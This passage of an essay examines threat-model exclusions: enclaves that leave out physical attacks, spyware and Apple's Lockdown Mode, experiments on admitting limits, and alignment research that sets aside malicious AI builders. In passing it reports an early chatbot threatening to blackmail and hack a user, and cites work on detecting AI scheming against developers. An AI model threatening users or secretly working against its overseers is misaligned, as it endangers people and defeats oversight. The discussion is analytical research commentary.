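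Schneier replies to the makers that the attacks do require physical access, "but that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to ...". The cloud provider owns the building and employs the technicians. A customer who buys an enclave because she does not want to trust the provider will not be much reassured to learn that the provider is responsible for physical security.

This problem is harder than the one in the American nuclear cases because enclave makers have assigned the excluded threat to the party that some customers wanted protection from. In the nuclear cases, the courts could point to the armed forces or the aviation authorities, which the neighbours did not fear.

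Schneier overstates his case a little. Many customers worry mainly about hackers or about other tenants on the same machine, and trust a large provider to secure its buildings. The exclusion matters little to them, but far more to customers who use enclaves to work with strangers.

Chuang and colleagues found several such customers among blockchain projects, where people who do not trust each other share a system for handling money. Some of these networks let anyone join with a computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is kept, so an operator could keep the machine at home and take as long as he liked over an attack. Yet projects often played down physical attacks as something that only a well-equipped laboratory could do. The researchers obtained the single master key shared by all the participating machines in one of these projects, Secret Network, which had a market value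 of $57 million.

These projects had misdescribed the protection they relied on, but more careful descriptions can also be confusing. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* describes enclaves as designed to protect data "even from malicious insiders", but reports at the end that the makers exclude attacks requiring physical access, which some insiders have. The makers' own terms can mislead too. *AMD SEV-SNP* says that AMD's enclaves treat the memory chips and their connections as untrusted. A reader could easily take this to mean that the enclaves are safe against someone who tampers with those parts, but the next section puts such tampering out of scope.

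In June 2025, Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues had already warned, in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, that an attestation does not reveal who is operating the machine. A customer could confirm that the enclave was genuine but not that it was in a guarded data centre. They proposed linking each attestation to a known provider. They also called on makers to include physical attacks in their threat models, though they expected this to require new chip designs.

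Most of them worked for Flashbots, a company behind BuilderNet, one of the blockchain systems that Chuang and colleagues tested. Flashbots responded that the attacks did not require it to change its threat model. It said that the researchers had used a non-production copy in a laboratory, and that the real system already restricted operators to avoid this kind of attack. Customers who had read the exclusion closely could therefore plan around it. Others had access to the same documents but did not plan around it, perhaps because an official check showed everything as fully trusted.

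### What changed in 2026

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the memory encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also says that a real fix needs new hardware, and adds that machines in tightly guarded data centres are much harder to attack in the meantime. Several blockchain projects have begun to check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors they know are in a safe place. These checks help, but they require some of the trust in the provider that enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

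The makers still exclude physical attacks but have become somewhat more flexible about them. In August 2026 AMD published *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (AMD, 2026), which concerns a different physical attack. AMD repeated that the attack was outside its threat model but released fixes anyway, as an extra layer of defence. The flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update, so fixing it was cheaper than replacing chips would have been. Intel (2026) describes a memory-protection mode for some of its products that adds cryptographic checks for altered data. Such improvements are welcome, but customers cannot hold a company to protection that it still declines to promise.

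Other designers have copied the exclusion into settings where it fits less well. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) proposes using enclaves to protect AI models on edge devices, which are computers outside data centres. It lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM among the attacks it does not cover. The disclosure is clear, and the method may still stop thieves who rely on software. But edge devices lack a data centre's guards, and the person holding the device will sometimes be the one most interested in copying the model.

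### Spies and the people who buy their tools

The chip makers' argument rests partly on the difficulty of stopping a determined attacker who has physical access to the machine. James Mickens, then a researcher at Microsoft, made a much broader version of that argument in a comic essay, *This World of Ours* (Mickens, 2014). He divides attackers into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and "not-Mossad". Against a former partner or a gang of spammers, he recommends strong passwords and common sense. Against Mossad, he jokingly suggests "magical amulets" or faking your own death and moving into a submarine, and says that neither would work.

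Mickens jokes, but his complaint is serious. He thinks researchers spend too much time on exotic attacks by attackers with very specific abilities, and too little on helping people choose passwords they can remember. An intelligence service that cannot break someone's encryption can steal their phone, bribe their colleagues or do something worse. Excluding such an attacker for this reason is sensible for most people, who are unlikely to interest a spy and have limited patience for security.

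*Mickens on Security* (Schneier, 2015) is a blog post containing an extract from the essay, to which several readers objected. A reader called Anura said that ordinary encryption is meant to make spying on everybody too expensive, so that spies have to choose their targets, and not to stop them from targeting an individual. Another, Evan, predicted that the distinction between Mossad and everyone else would blur, because former intelligence workers could make a lot of money by selling their techniques.

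NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sold governments a program called Pegasus that could take over a phone. In July 2021, a group of newspapers reported on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers, allegedly of people whom NSO's customers wanted to target, including journalists and opposition politicians. Amnesty International found that Pegasus could infect a fully updated iPhone, in some cases without the owner doing anything.

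Apple's head of security, Ivan Krstić, responded at the time that such attacks cost millions of dollars to develop and did not threaten the overwhelming majority of users, which was probably true but did not help the journalists.

The cryptographer Matthew Green criticised this attitude in *A Case Against Security Nihilism* (2021). He accepted that no phone will ever be completely secure and that a rich enough attacker will usually find a way in. But he wrote that NSO had managed to "democratize access to exploit technology" by developing attacks once and selling them to many governments. Each use carries a risk that somebody will discover the attack and Apple will block it. If Apple made attacks more expensive to develop and easier to detect, NSO could no longer use them so freely. In Green's view, a world in which only a handful of rich governments can break into phones is not a good one,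 but it is better than one in which any dictator can pay to do it.

The blog Pixel Envy, in a response to *A Case Against Security Nihilism*, pointed out that many of NSO's customers were extremely wealthy countries with terrible human rights records. Higher prices might exclude poorer dictators and leave the richer ones. A speaker on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever also doubted that any realistic spending could currently make a company a match for a state, but added that nobody on the programme favoured giving up. Both objections are fair, but neither shows that raising the price is useless, because even a rich government has to ration an attack if each use might reveal it.

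### How well Lockdown Mode has held

In July 2022 Apple announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for the few people whom commercial spyware might target. It blocks most types of message attachment, switches off some web features and refuses certain invitations and calls from strangers, which removes many of the routes attackers use. Fortune (2022) reported that the spyware researcher Ron Deibert expected the setting to raise spyware companies' costs and make it much harder for repressive governments to hack people at high risk.

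The usual objection to strong security is that it makes products worse for everybody. Apple got around this by making it optional. Most people would not accept a phone that blocks attachments, but a journalist who fears her government might be glad to.

The published evidence is encouraging. In March 2026 Apple said it was "not aware of any successful mercenary spyware attacks" on a device with Lockdown Mode enabled. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who leads Amnesty International's security laboratory, said his team had not seen one either, according to MacTrast's *iPhones in Lockdown Mode Have Never Been Hacked* (2026). His statement is stronger evidence than Apple's because Amnesty investigates infected phones and has no stake in selling them.

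There is also evidence that Lockdown Mode has stopped attacks. According to Particle.news' news summary *Apple Says No Devices in Lockdown Mode Have Been Hacked*, Deibert's group, Citizen Lab, has documented Lockdown Mode blocking both Pegasus and a rival program, Predator. Google's researchers found that some spyware stops trying to infect a phone once it detects the setting. Citizen Lab reported in 2023 that Lockdown Mode had warned some targets during an attack, but suspected that NSO later found a way to avoid triggering the warnings.

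MacTrast's headline goes too far, however, because "never been hacked" is a stronger claim than "not aware of any", and the best spyware goes undetected. Lockdown Mode's users are also a small and unusually careful group who probably install updates promptly, so some of their safety may have other causes. The failed attacks are better evidence than the clean record because they show the setting itself working. Apple also pays outside researchers extra for finding ways around Lockdown Mode, with total rewards that can exceed $5 million, which suggests that it takes the problem seriously and does not consider the setting unbreakable.

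The threat has become hard to dismiss as unusual. In August 2026 Apple warned users in 110 countries that spyware might have targeted them and recommended Lockdown Mode, according to TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware*. heise's *Apple*, a German news report, adds that Apple made its March statement while urging owners of iPhones with outdated software to update because of known attacks.

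Mickens was right that Apple cannot stop an intelligence service from bugging a journalist's flat. But he would also have told her not to bother resisting phone spyware, and a company with enough money and motivation made real progress against it within a decade.

### Why people resent some exclusions and accept others

| | Disclosure | Users' understanding | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tor | In the first design paper and, for years, the user overview; weaker on current public pages | Good among experts, patchy among others | A developer proposed a wider scope in 2023; some fixes made, some unfunded |
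| Intel and AMD enclaves | In technical documents | Some customers built systems that depended on the missing protection | Scope unchanged; AMD has fixed one excluded attack |
| Apple and state spyware | General statements that such attacks were rare | Targets could do little with the information before 2022 | Optional protection since 2022 |

Much of the anger about enclaves came from people who were worried about the very attacker that was excluded. Tor's exclusion also covers the attacker that some of its users fear most, but it has not caused similar resentment. Those users fear powerful intelligence services, which are the organisations most likely to watch both ends of a connection.

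Tor's designers had told those users about the limit before they came to depend on the software, and offered nothing that might have seemed to make up for it. An enclave customer, by contrast, receives a signed attestation that seems to confirm she can trust the machine. The Tor Project is also a non-profit that gives its software away, so people may be more forgiving of it than of companies that charge for security.

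The reasons for an exclusion also need to remain true. Each of these three rested partly on a belief about attackers that was wrong or went out of date. Tor's designers assumed that matching traffic was always accurate, enclave customers assumed that physical attacks needed an expensive laboratory, and many experts assumed that only states could build state-grade tools and that few people would ever face them. In each case, critics asked for the exclusion to be reconsidered given the new facts, and seldom for perfect protection. Tor's developers and Apple have partly reconsidered theirs. Intel and AMD have the strongest technical excuse for moving slowly, since they cannot rewire chips already sold.

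They could still make the existing exclusion much easier to notice. Rezabek and colleagues propose identifying the provider in each attestation. A customer would then see who physically controls the machine when she is deciding whether to send it her secrets, a moment when she is unlikely to be thinking of a table in a technical paper.

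## Experiments on admitting limits and keeping trust

A company that puts an exclusion where customers will notice it may lose their trust. Researchers have tested how people react to such admissions, mostly with messages about vaccines, official statistics and scandals. They randomly assign people to read different versions of a message, so any difference in the replies probably comes from the wording.

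### Four reactions to an admission

Researchers can separately measure four reactions to an admission of limits: belief in the message, trust in the speaker, willingness to accept the risk, and support for regulation. Suppose a ferry company tells its passengers that the lifeboats would be useless in a hurricane. One passenger believes this and trusts the company more for admitting it, but she also cancels her hurricane-season trip and asks her representative for a law to keep ferries in port during storms. It would be misleading to report only that the admission "reduced confidence", because her trust in the company increased.

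A plan's credibility consists of belief and trust. People's willingness to accept a risk doesn't by itself make a plan legitimate, because somebody may have misled them about the risk.

### Trust can rise while acceptance falls

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either a vague or a specific description of a hypothetical vaccine. A vague description might call it "sufficiently effective", while a specific negative one might say that it was less effective than a flu vaccine. Specific negative descriptions made people less willing to get the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to get it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

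Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that vague reassurance even lowered people's willingness to get vaccinated. *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, by Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, describes the specific bad news as "barely more damaging" than the vague text. An authority that avoided the bad news would therefore have gained few vaccinations and lost some trust.

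Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues that people who hesitate after reading bad news do so for a reason, so authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth having. This is plausible for a vaccine that is somewhat weaker than another. It would be harder to explain why people should accept a danger that nobody can control.

Trust and acceptance also diverged in an experiment on nuclear power. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones, which gave risks as well as benefits, disclosed uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. British participants found the balanced text about a nuclear plant more trustworthy than the persuasive text, but those who read the persuasive text supported nuclear power more strongly. A company that wants permission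 to build something, and can accept slightly less trust, therefore has a motive to leave out the risks.

The same researchers tested messages about COVID-19 vaccines on 2,928 British adults who had not yet had one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the trustworthiness of the balanced text at 5.39 on average and the persuasive text at 5.28, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Intentions to get the vaccine did not differ either. But people who already doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced text more, while the most enthusiastic 14% trusted the persuasive text slightly more. If this pattern holds for AI, candour will help a developer most with people who are already suspicious of it.

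Neither experiment isolates the effect of admitting a weakness, because the balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways. The texts also came from an unnamed source, but people usually know which company wrote a safety plan and may already have an opinion of it.

In two further experiments, telling participants about the limits of vaccination did not reduce their intention to get vaccinated, but it also did not make them more likely to plan other precautions afterwards. This weakens one argument for disclosure, that it lets people protect themselves against the remaining risk.

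### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

Much more research concerns uncertainty about facts. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, asked 1,122 people to read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". These were the average ratings out of seven:

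| What participants read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain but did not reduce trust in the writers. The verbal warning reduced trust in the number and, to a lesser extent, in the writers.

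Researchers often compare experiments using *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. Across four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, adding a range lowered trust in the number by a *d* of 0.15 compared with the figure alone, and adding a verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. If answers follow a bell curve, someone who had read the range would still trust the number more than someone who had read the figure alone about 46% of the time, compared with 35% for someone who had read the verbal warning. The effects on trust in the source were smaller, at 0.03 for a range, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.21 for a verbal warning.

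In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about a real article. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and one added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. The statisticians already had a good reputation with these readers, who rated their trustworthiness 5.28 out of seven on average. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants, found that giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

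Some wording had no effect because people did not notice it. When van der Bles and her colleagues added only the word "estimated", participants thought the number was as certain as before. An exclusion that follows only from a definition may likewise not reduce trust in a developer, because most readers will not notice it.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, suggest that the average effect of admitting uncertainty on trust is small. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had found no effect individually, and found no overall effect on trust in the speaker. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. Petersen and his colleagues may have found a benefit partly because they compared candour with vague reassurance, whereas these studies compared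 messages with and without a statement of uncertainty.

*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that the effect of communicating uncertainty depends on the kind of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge slightly increased credibility (*d* = 0.09) and did not change people's attitudes to the subject. Saying that experts disagree, or that measurements are imprecise, made attitudes slightly less favourable but did not change credibility.

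An average near zero can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews earlier research in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* points out that the same person may also think a speaker more honest but less able. This matters for an AI developer because the public needs the developer to be competent at safety as well as honest about its limits.

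### When stressing uncertainty misleads

Emphasising uncertainty can damage trust. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, changed its information about vaccines and autism. The earlier text clearly stated that there is no link, while the new one emphasised that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the two texts, with a sample of 2,989 American adults according to LISAvienna, an Austrian life-sciences organisation. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and generally trusted the agency less.

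Extensive research has found no link between vaccines and autism, so the new text gave readers a false picture of the evidence. Some readers may also have lost trust because they knew the CDC had reversed its position. Robert Böhm, who led the study, recommends that authorities explain how any uncertainty fits into the research as a whole and tell people clearly what to do. This means an AI developer's admission should match the evidence. A developer that exaggerates a threat it cannot control may frighten people without informing them, and they may later hold that against it.

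### Mentioning an objection and answering it

Suppose a charity writes in its appeal, "Some people say that donations never reach the villages." It could leave that objection unanswered, or answer it by adding that independent auditors traced nearly all of last year's money to the villages. Researchers call both versions two-sided messages, but readers respond to them differently.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher, combined 107 studies of two-sided messages in a 1999 meta-analysis. The studies had 20,111 participants in total, according to *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, a popular summary. Outside advertising, messages that answered an objection were more credible and more persuasive than one-sided messages, while messages that mentioned an objection without answering it were no more credible and were less persuasive. An earlier meta-analysis had found the same pattern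 for persuasion. The effects were small, as is usual in persuasion research, where a typical correlation is about 0.1.

Advertising is an exception. O'Keefe found that an advertisement that merely admits a flaw gains credibility and is about as persuasive as one that does not. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising also found that admitting a flaw makes the advertiser more credible, and that the effect on customers depends on the amount and importance of the negative information. Readers expect advertisements to boast, so an admission may surprise them. Advertisers can also choose a flaw that hardly matters, such as a mouthwash's unpleasant taste.

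A developer that writes "we cannot stop a malicious builder" and then moves on has mentioned the objection without answering it. If the statement is true, the developer cannot honestly refute it, but it can explain why the rest of the plan is still useful and who should deal with malicious builders. Bengio does this when he admits that someone could remove his guardrail and then calls for international agreements. His answer is weaker than the charity's because it relies on agreements that may never exist, while the charity's auditors have already finished their work. O'Keefe's results give good reason to add an explanation, but they do not show that a promise that somebody else will act would satisfy readers.

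### Who breaks the news

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal a weakness in their own case before the other side can, which they call stealing thunder. Psychologists have tested whether this also protects a reputation. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, told 201 Canadian students about Brian Wallace, an invented politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted prohibited donations. Students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 9 when an oversight committee revealed the donations, 4.75 when he revealed them himself, and 5.63 when he also explained why he was coming forward.

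The researchers then pooled this experiment with five others, totaling 1,573 students. Confessing first again made the speaker seem more trustworthy and, to a smaller extent, more expert. Explaining the confession made the speaker seem even more trustworthy, but not more expert. These benefits did not depend on whether the speaker (a politician or, in some experiments, a doctor) had done anything to repair the harm. A developer might therefore gain trust without making anybody safer, by disclosing a gap that it has made no effort to close.

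Disclosing bad news first may not work on everybody. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found it effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. An experiment on brands suggests that it may also help less when the bad news is a dangerous product than when it is a moral failing. The evidence from real crises is weaker because they are not randomly assigned. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real cases and concluded that the tactic may work differently in different cultures.

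The timing of disclosure might help explain the anger about secure enclaves. Intel and AMD state in their technical documents that their protections exclude physical attacks, but a customer who had never read those documents would have learned this only when researchers broke the chips, so to her the researchers would seem to have disclosed it first.

### When the bad news comes later

Admitting limits may reduce trust at first but protect it after something goes wrong. To test this, Stedtnitz and her colleagues asked 2,165 British adults in December 2020 about a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine. Everyone saw an estimate of its safety or effectiveness, and some also saw a range around the estimate. The range did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to get the vaccine. Participants then saw new data that were worse than the estimate but just inside the range. Those who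 had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine.

Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, also measured trust in the government. They showed 328 British adults either a confident or an uncertain official announcement about how well vaccines work, followed by conflicting information. Trust (*d* = 0.34) and willingness to get vaccinated both fell further among those who had read the confident announcement.

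In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues studied a more serious danger. A fictitious health authority told 800 participants that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and later evidence overturned this claim. The authority lost less trust when it had communicated uncertainty at the start.

By analogy, people who know that a safety plan excludes malicious builders may be less angry with the developer if such a builder causes a disaster. But the developer would benefit in this way even if it could have helped prevent the disaster and did not try. In all three experiments, the bad news was something an authority could respond to, for example by changing its advice. Nobody tested how people react to a catastrophe the authority had called uncontrollable.

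### How far the findings carry over to AI

Most of these experiments tested modest admissions, such as that a vaccine is somewhat less effective or that an unemployment rate is uncertain. Saying "we cannot stop this and it could kill many people" is a much larger admission, and three other differences could matter as much as its size.

Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that people tolerate numerical ranges partly because a precise range implies that the speaker has some control over the uncertainty. A developer that calls a threat uncontrollable is telling people the opposite, so the most reassuring findings may not apply to the most important admissions.

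A developer also has no reliable figure for the danger from malicious builders, so it would probably have to describe the danger in words, which did worse than numerical ranges in the experiments. Inventing a precise range would avoid this problem, but it would be dishonest.

People can usually refuse a vaccine, but they also have less choice about AI, because nobody can individually opt out of the risk that someone might build a dangerous one. For most people, not accepting that risk means asking the government to act. Support for regulation is therefore especially important, but the experiments provide little evidence about it. Stedtnitz and colleagues sort earlier studies by whether they measured trust in the source, trust in science, belief in the claim or intention to act on it. The nearest result they cite is by Daoust and Bastien (2021), who found that showing the uncertainty in projections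 of COVID-19 deaths did not change support for preventive health measures.

Experiments with AI systems have tested smaller admissions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI began its answers with "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. A developer's admission about malicious builders could similarly lower trust in a safety plan to the level the plan deserves, so a fall in trust after an admission is not necessarily a reason against making it.

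### An experiment on a lethal, uncontrollable threat

A better test would show each participant a one-page safety plan from an AI developer. The plan would describe how the developer prevents its own AI from causing harm, and only one paragraph would vary between six versions:

1. The paragraph covers an unrelated subject and does not mention malicious builders.
2. The developer writes that it takes every threat seriously and has strong protections.
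3. The developer writes that someone else could deliberately build a dangerous AI, that it cannot stop this, and that a few people could die.
4. The wording is the same, except that many people could die.
5. The developer makes the admission in version 4 and explains what the rest of the plan still prevents, who is responsible for stopping malicious builders and what they have done so far.
6. A journalist reveals the facts in version 4, which the developer had left out.

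Comparing the fourth version with the first would show how much trust the admission loses, and comparing it with the second would show whether vague reassurance keeps more trust. The third version would test whether findings about smaller dangers still hold when many lives are at stake. The last two would test the value of answering the objection and of disclosing it first.

Researchers should ask about honesty and competence separately, and measure belief in the danger separately from belief that the plan prevents accidents. To measure acceptance, they could ask whether the developer should be allowed to release its AI, and whether participants support a licensing law that would make AI services more expensive. They could then offer participants the chance to send a message to their representative, because people who support regulation in a survey may not take two minutes to ask for it.

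The effects may be small, so the experiment would need many participants. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 15.7/*d*² people in each. For a *d* of 0.1, that is about 1,570 people per version, or 9,420 across all six versions.

A month later, the researchers could ask the same people to read about a fictional disaster. Half would read that a malicious builder caused it, and half that the developer's own AI malfunctioned. If the earlier admission protects the developer's reputation only in the first case, people are probably distinguishing between the threat the developer said its strategy excluded and the one it promised to prevent. If the admission helps equally in both cases, conceding that malicious builders can't be controlled might also let a developer escape blame for its own failures.

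Participants would know or suspect that an invented developer was not real, a common weakness in this research. A real company could run part of the experiment on its own website, as the BBC did. The BBC could leave the range out of some articles because nobody's life depended on it. A company that knows of a lethal risk should not hide it from some users to see how they react, but it could warn all of them and vary where the warning appears and what explanation follows.

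## How alignment research sets aside malicious AI builders

Alignment researchers vary in how openly they admit that their work leaves out malicious builders, whereas the admissions in the experiments on candour were usually hard to miss. Some researchers discuss these builders at length, while others define their terms in a way that keeps the subject from coming up. As early as 2016, Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy pointed out in *Unethical Research* that hundreds of papers had been published on how to create a safe machine but, to their knowledge, none on how someone might design a malevolent one.

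### Russell's Dr. Evil

Most AI systems pursue a fixed objective, and Stuart Russell thinks people can almost never specify one completely. He proposes building machines that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would learn those preferences from how people behave. It would also have a reason to let people switch it off, because they may know that it is about to do something they would hate.

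In the last chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) considers who would refuse to use the design he proposes. He imagines rules that require software to meet a standard of safety and controllability before anyone can sell it or connect it to the Internet. The software industry might find such rules painful, he writes, but they would be "intolerable for Dr. Evil", who is plotting world domination. Criminals, terrorists and rogue states would have reasons to get around the rules. Russell worries less that their schemes would succeed than that they would lose control of badly designed machines they had given evil objectives and weapons.

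Russell still thinks rules are worth having, just as laws against murder are worth having even though people break them. But he expects "a very serious policing problem", because the world is already losing to malicious software and cybercrime, which by one estimate had over two billion victims and cost about $600 billion a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others have proposed using beneficial AI to find and destroy malicious AI. Russell would use whatever tools exist, but he finds the prospect of people huddling in bunkers while superintelligent machines fight each other "hardly reassuring". He would rather stop malicious AI before it gets started, and suggests beginning with an international campaign against cybercrime.

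Russell has since repeated the concession. He has described misuse in lectures as completely unsolved, and in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he calls enforcement "more problematic, given our lack of success in containing malware". The 2022 essay in which he makes the same comparison also mentions the drastic remedy of banning intelligent machines, as people do in the novels *Erewhon* and *Dune*.

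The comparison with malware fits people who alter open-weight models better than people who train a powerful AI from scratch. Open-weight models are as easy to copy as a computer virus, whereas training from scratch requires equipment that gives the police more to look for.

Russell's design could also protect people from a malicious user, though not from a malicious builder. A machine that took everyone's preferences into account would presumably not help one man enslave the rest, although Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the unsolved problems. Someone who wanted such help would therefore have to "remove the safety catch", as Russell puts it, or build a different machine.

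### Whose intentions count

Other researchers have chosen a narrower aim. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, defined an AI as aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Researchers call this intent alignment. An AI aligned in this sense can still fail, for example by misunderstanding an instruction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses a similar definition and separates the technical question of how to align an AI from the ethical question of which goals it should have.

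This separation lets engineers work on the technical question before philosophers agree on the ethical one. But it removes the protection that Russell's design offered against malicious users. An AI with perfect intent alignment would try to help an operator who wanted to take over the world.

Google DeepMind's plan leaves out a developer who builds an AI to help him commit a massacre, as its definitions suggested and its detailed discussion of risks confirms. Shah and colleagues sort risks partly by who has bad intentions, and their scheme allows for the user or the AI but not the developer. But they count a person who modifies or deploys an AI as a user, so a criminal retraining a stolen model counts as misuse.

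Shah and colleagues' categories of mistakes and structural risks do not cover the massacre either, because developers do not intend the consequences of mistakes, and nobody intends structural harms. They define misalignment more precisely as an AI causing harm for reasons its designers would not endorse, which also excludes the massacre because these designers would endorse all of the AI's reasons.

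Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind say their definition of misuse is similar to the definition of "malicious use" that Miles Brundage and colleagues published in 2018. But unlike Google DeepMind's definition, Brundage's covers malicious builders, because it includes any person or organisation that deploys AI to undermine somebody else's security, whatever the developer wanted.

Shah and colleagues probably leave out malicious developers because their plan groups risks by what a developer can do to reduce them, and a developer will not try to reduce its own malice. Still, they openly put mistakes and structural risks out of scope and explain why, whereas they cover malicious developers only with a general warning that their list is not exhaustive. One of their proposals would help anyway, which is to use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly fixing security flaws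 in critical infrastructure. This would make an attack harder no matter who had built the attacker's AI.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* explicitly excludes misuse, but it excludes malicious developers only through its definition of misalignment. The paper examines how developers could show that an AI is not secretly working against them. A developer planning a massacre could honestly show this about an AI that is loyal to him.

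In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) openly but briefly exclude malicious use, writing that catastrophes resulting from it are "not an AI problem".

Some definitions do not exclude malicious builders. Bengio and colleagues allow an AI to be misaligned with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. They give the example of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them, which they call misaligned because nobody intended it to write this. If a blackmailer had trained the chatbot to make threats, it would be aligned with his intentions but misaligned with society's.

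| Work | Whose intentions or interests count | How it treats malicious builders |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | People in general | Openly leaves them to the police and to international agreements |
| Christiano | The operator | Leaves them out by definition |
| *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* | The developer | Openly excludes misuse, and leaves out malicious developers by definition |
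| Shah and colleagues | The developer | Leave them out by definition, with a warning that the categories are not exhaustive |
| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues | People in general | Openly exclude malicious use, in half a sentence |
| Bengio and colleagues | Depends on the context | Include them if society's intentions count |

One sentence would fix most of the hidden exclusions: "We assume that the developer wants to prevent harm." Adding it would not weaken any of the papers' results, and it would show other people which problem they still have to solve.

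### The case for a bounded field

A method for building safe AI has no effect unless a developer uses it. Researchers therefore have to design for developers who want to reduce risk, just as the inventor of the seat belt had to design for drivers who would fasten it. Some researchers acknowledge this when critics raise it, and add that working on methods for careful developers does not mean predicting that every developer will be careful.

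This is a good argument for leaving malicious builders out of alignment research, whose methods need the builder's cooperation, but not out of technical safety research as a whole. Without that cooperation, engineers can still protect AI models from theft, look for ways to make open-weight models harder to retrain for harmful purposes, or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Aligned AI might also protect people from other people's dangerous AI. If careful developers have the most powerful systems, they can use them to repel attacks and to stay ahead in research. Alignment research would then reduce the danger from malicious builders even if those builders never adopted it. For this to work, the careful developers have to stay ahead, and defence cannot be much harder than attack. The second condition may fail in biology, where Shah and colleagues consider defence "especially difficult". A lead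 of several months in AI would help little if vaccinating the world took longer.

Another argument is that stopping attackers takes different skills from preventing accidents. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of risks for people who audit AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". For example, an engineer who checks whether a chatbot gives wrong medical advice may know little about how criminals work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes the same division, assigning unintended behaviour to safety and deliberate attacks to security.

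This division is sensible if the two fields together cover every threat, but both can miss a malicious builder. Safety researchers can leave him to the security experts because he causes harm on purpose. But *AI Safety vs. AI Security* describes attackers as people who exploit a system's weaknesses, for instance by deceiving, stealing from or sabotaging an AI. The malicious builder doesn't exploit any weakness, because the AI is his and works as he intended. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* avoids this gap by putting intentional harmful use of AI in the same category as attacks on AI.

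Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that "a theory that cannot place boundaries to its domain is inevitably vacuous". Almost any human activity can lead to an unforeseen disaster. For example, people's appetite for meat has increased the number of cows, whose methane warms the climate. If alignment included every unforeseen disaster, no technology would count as safe.

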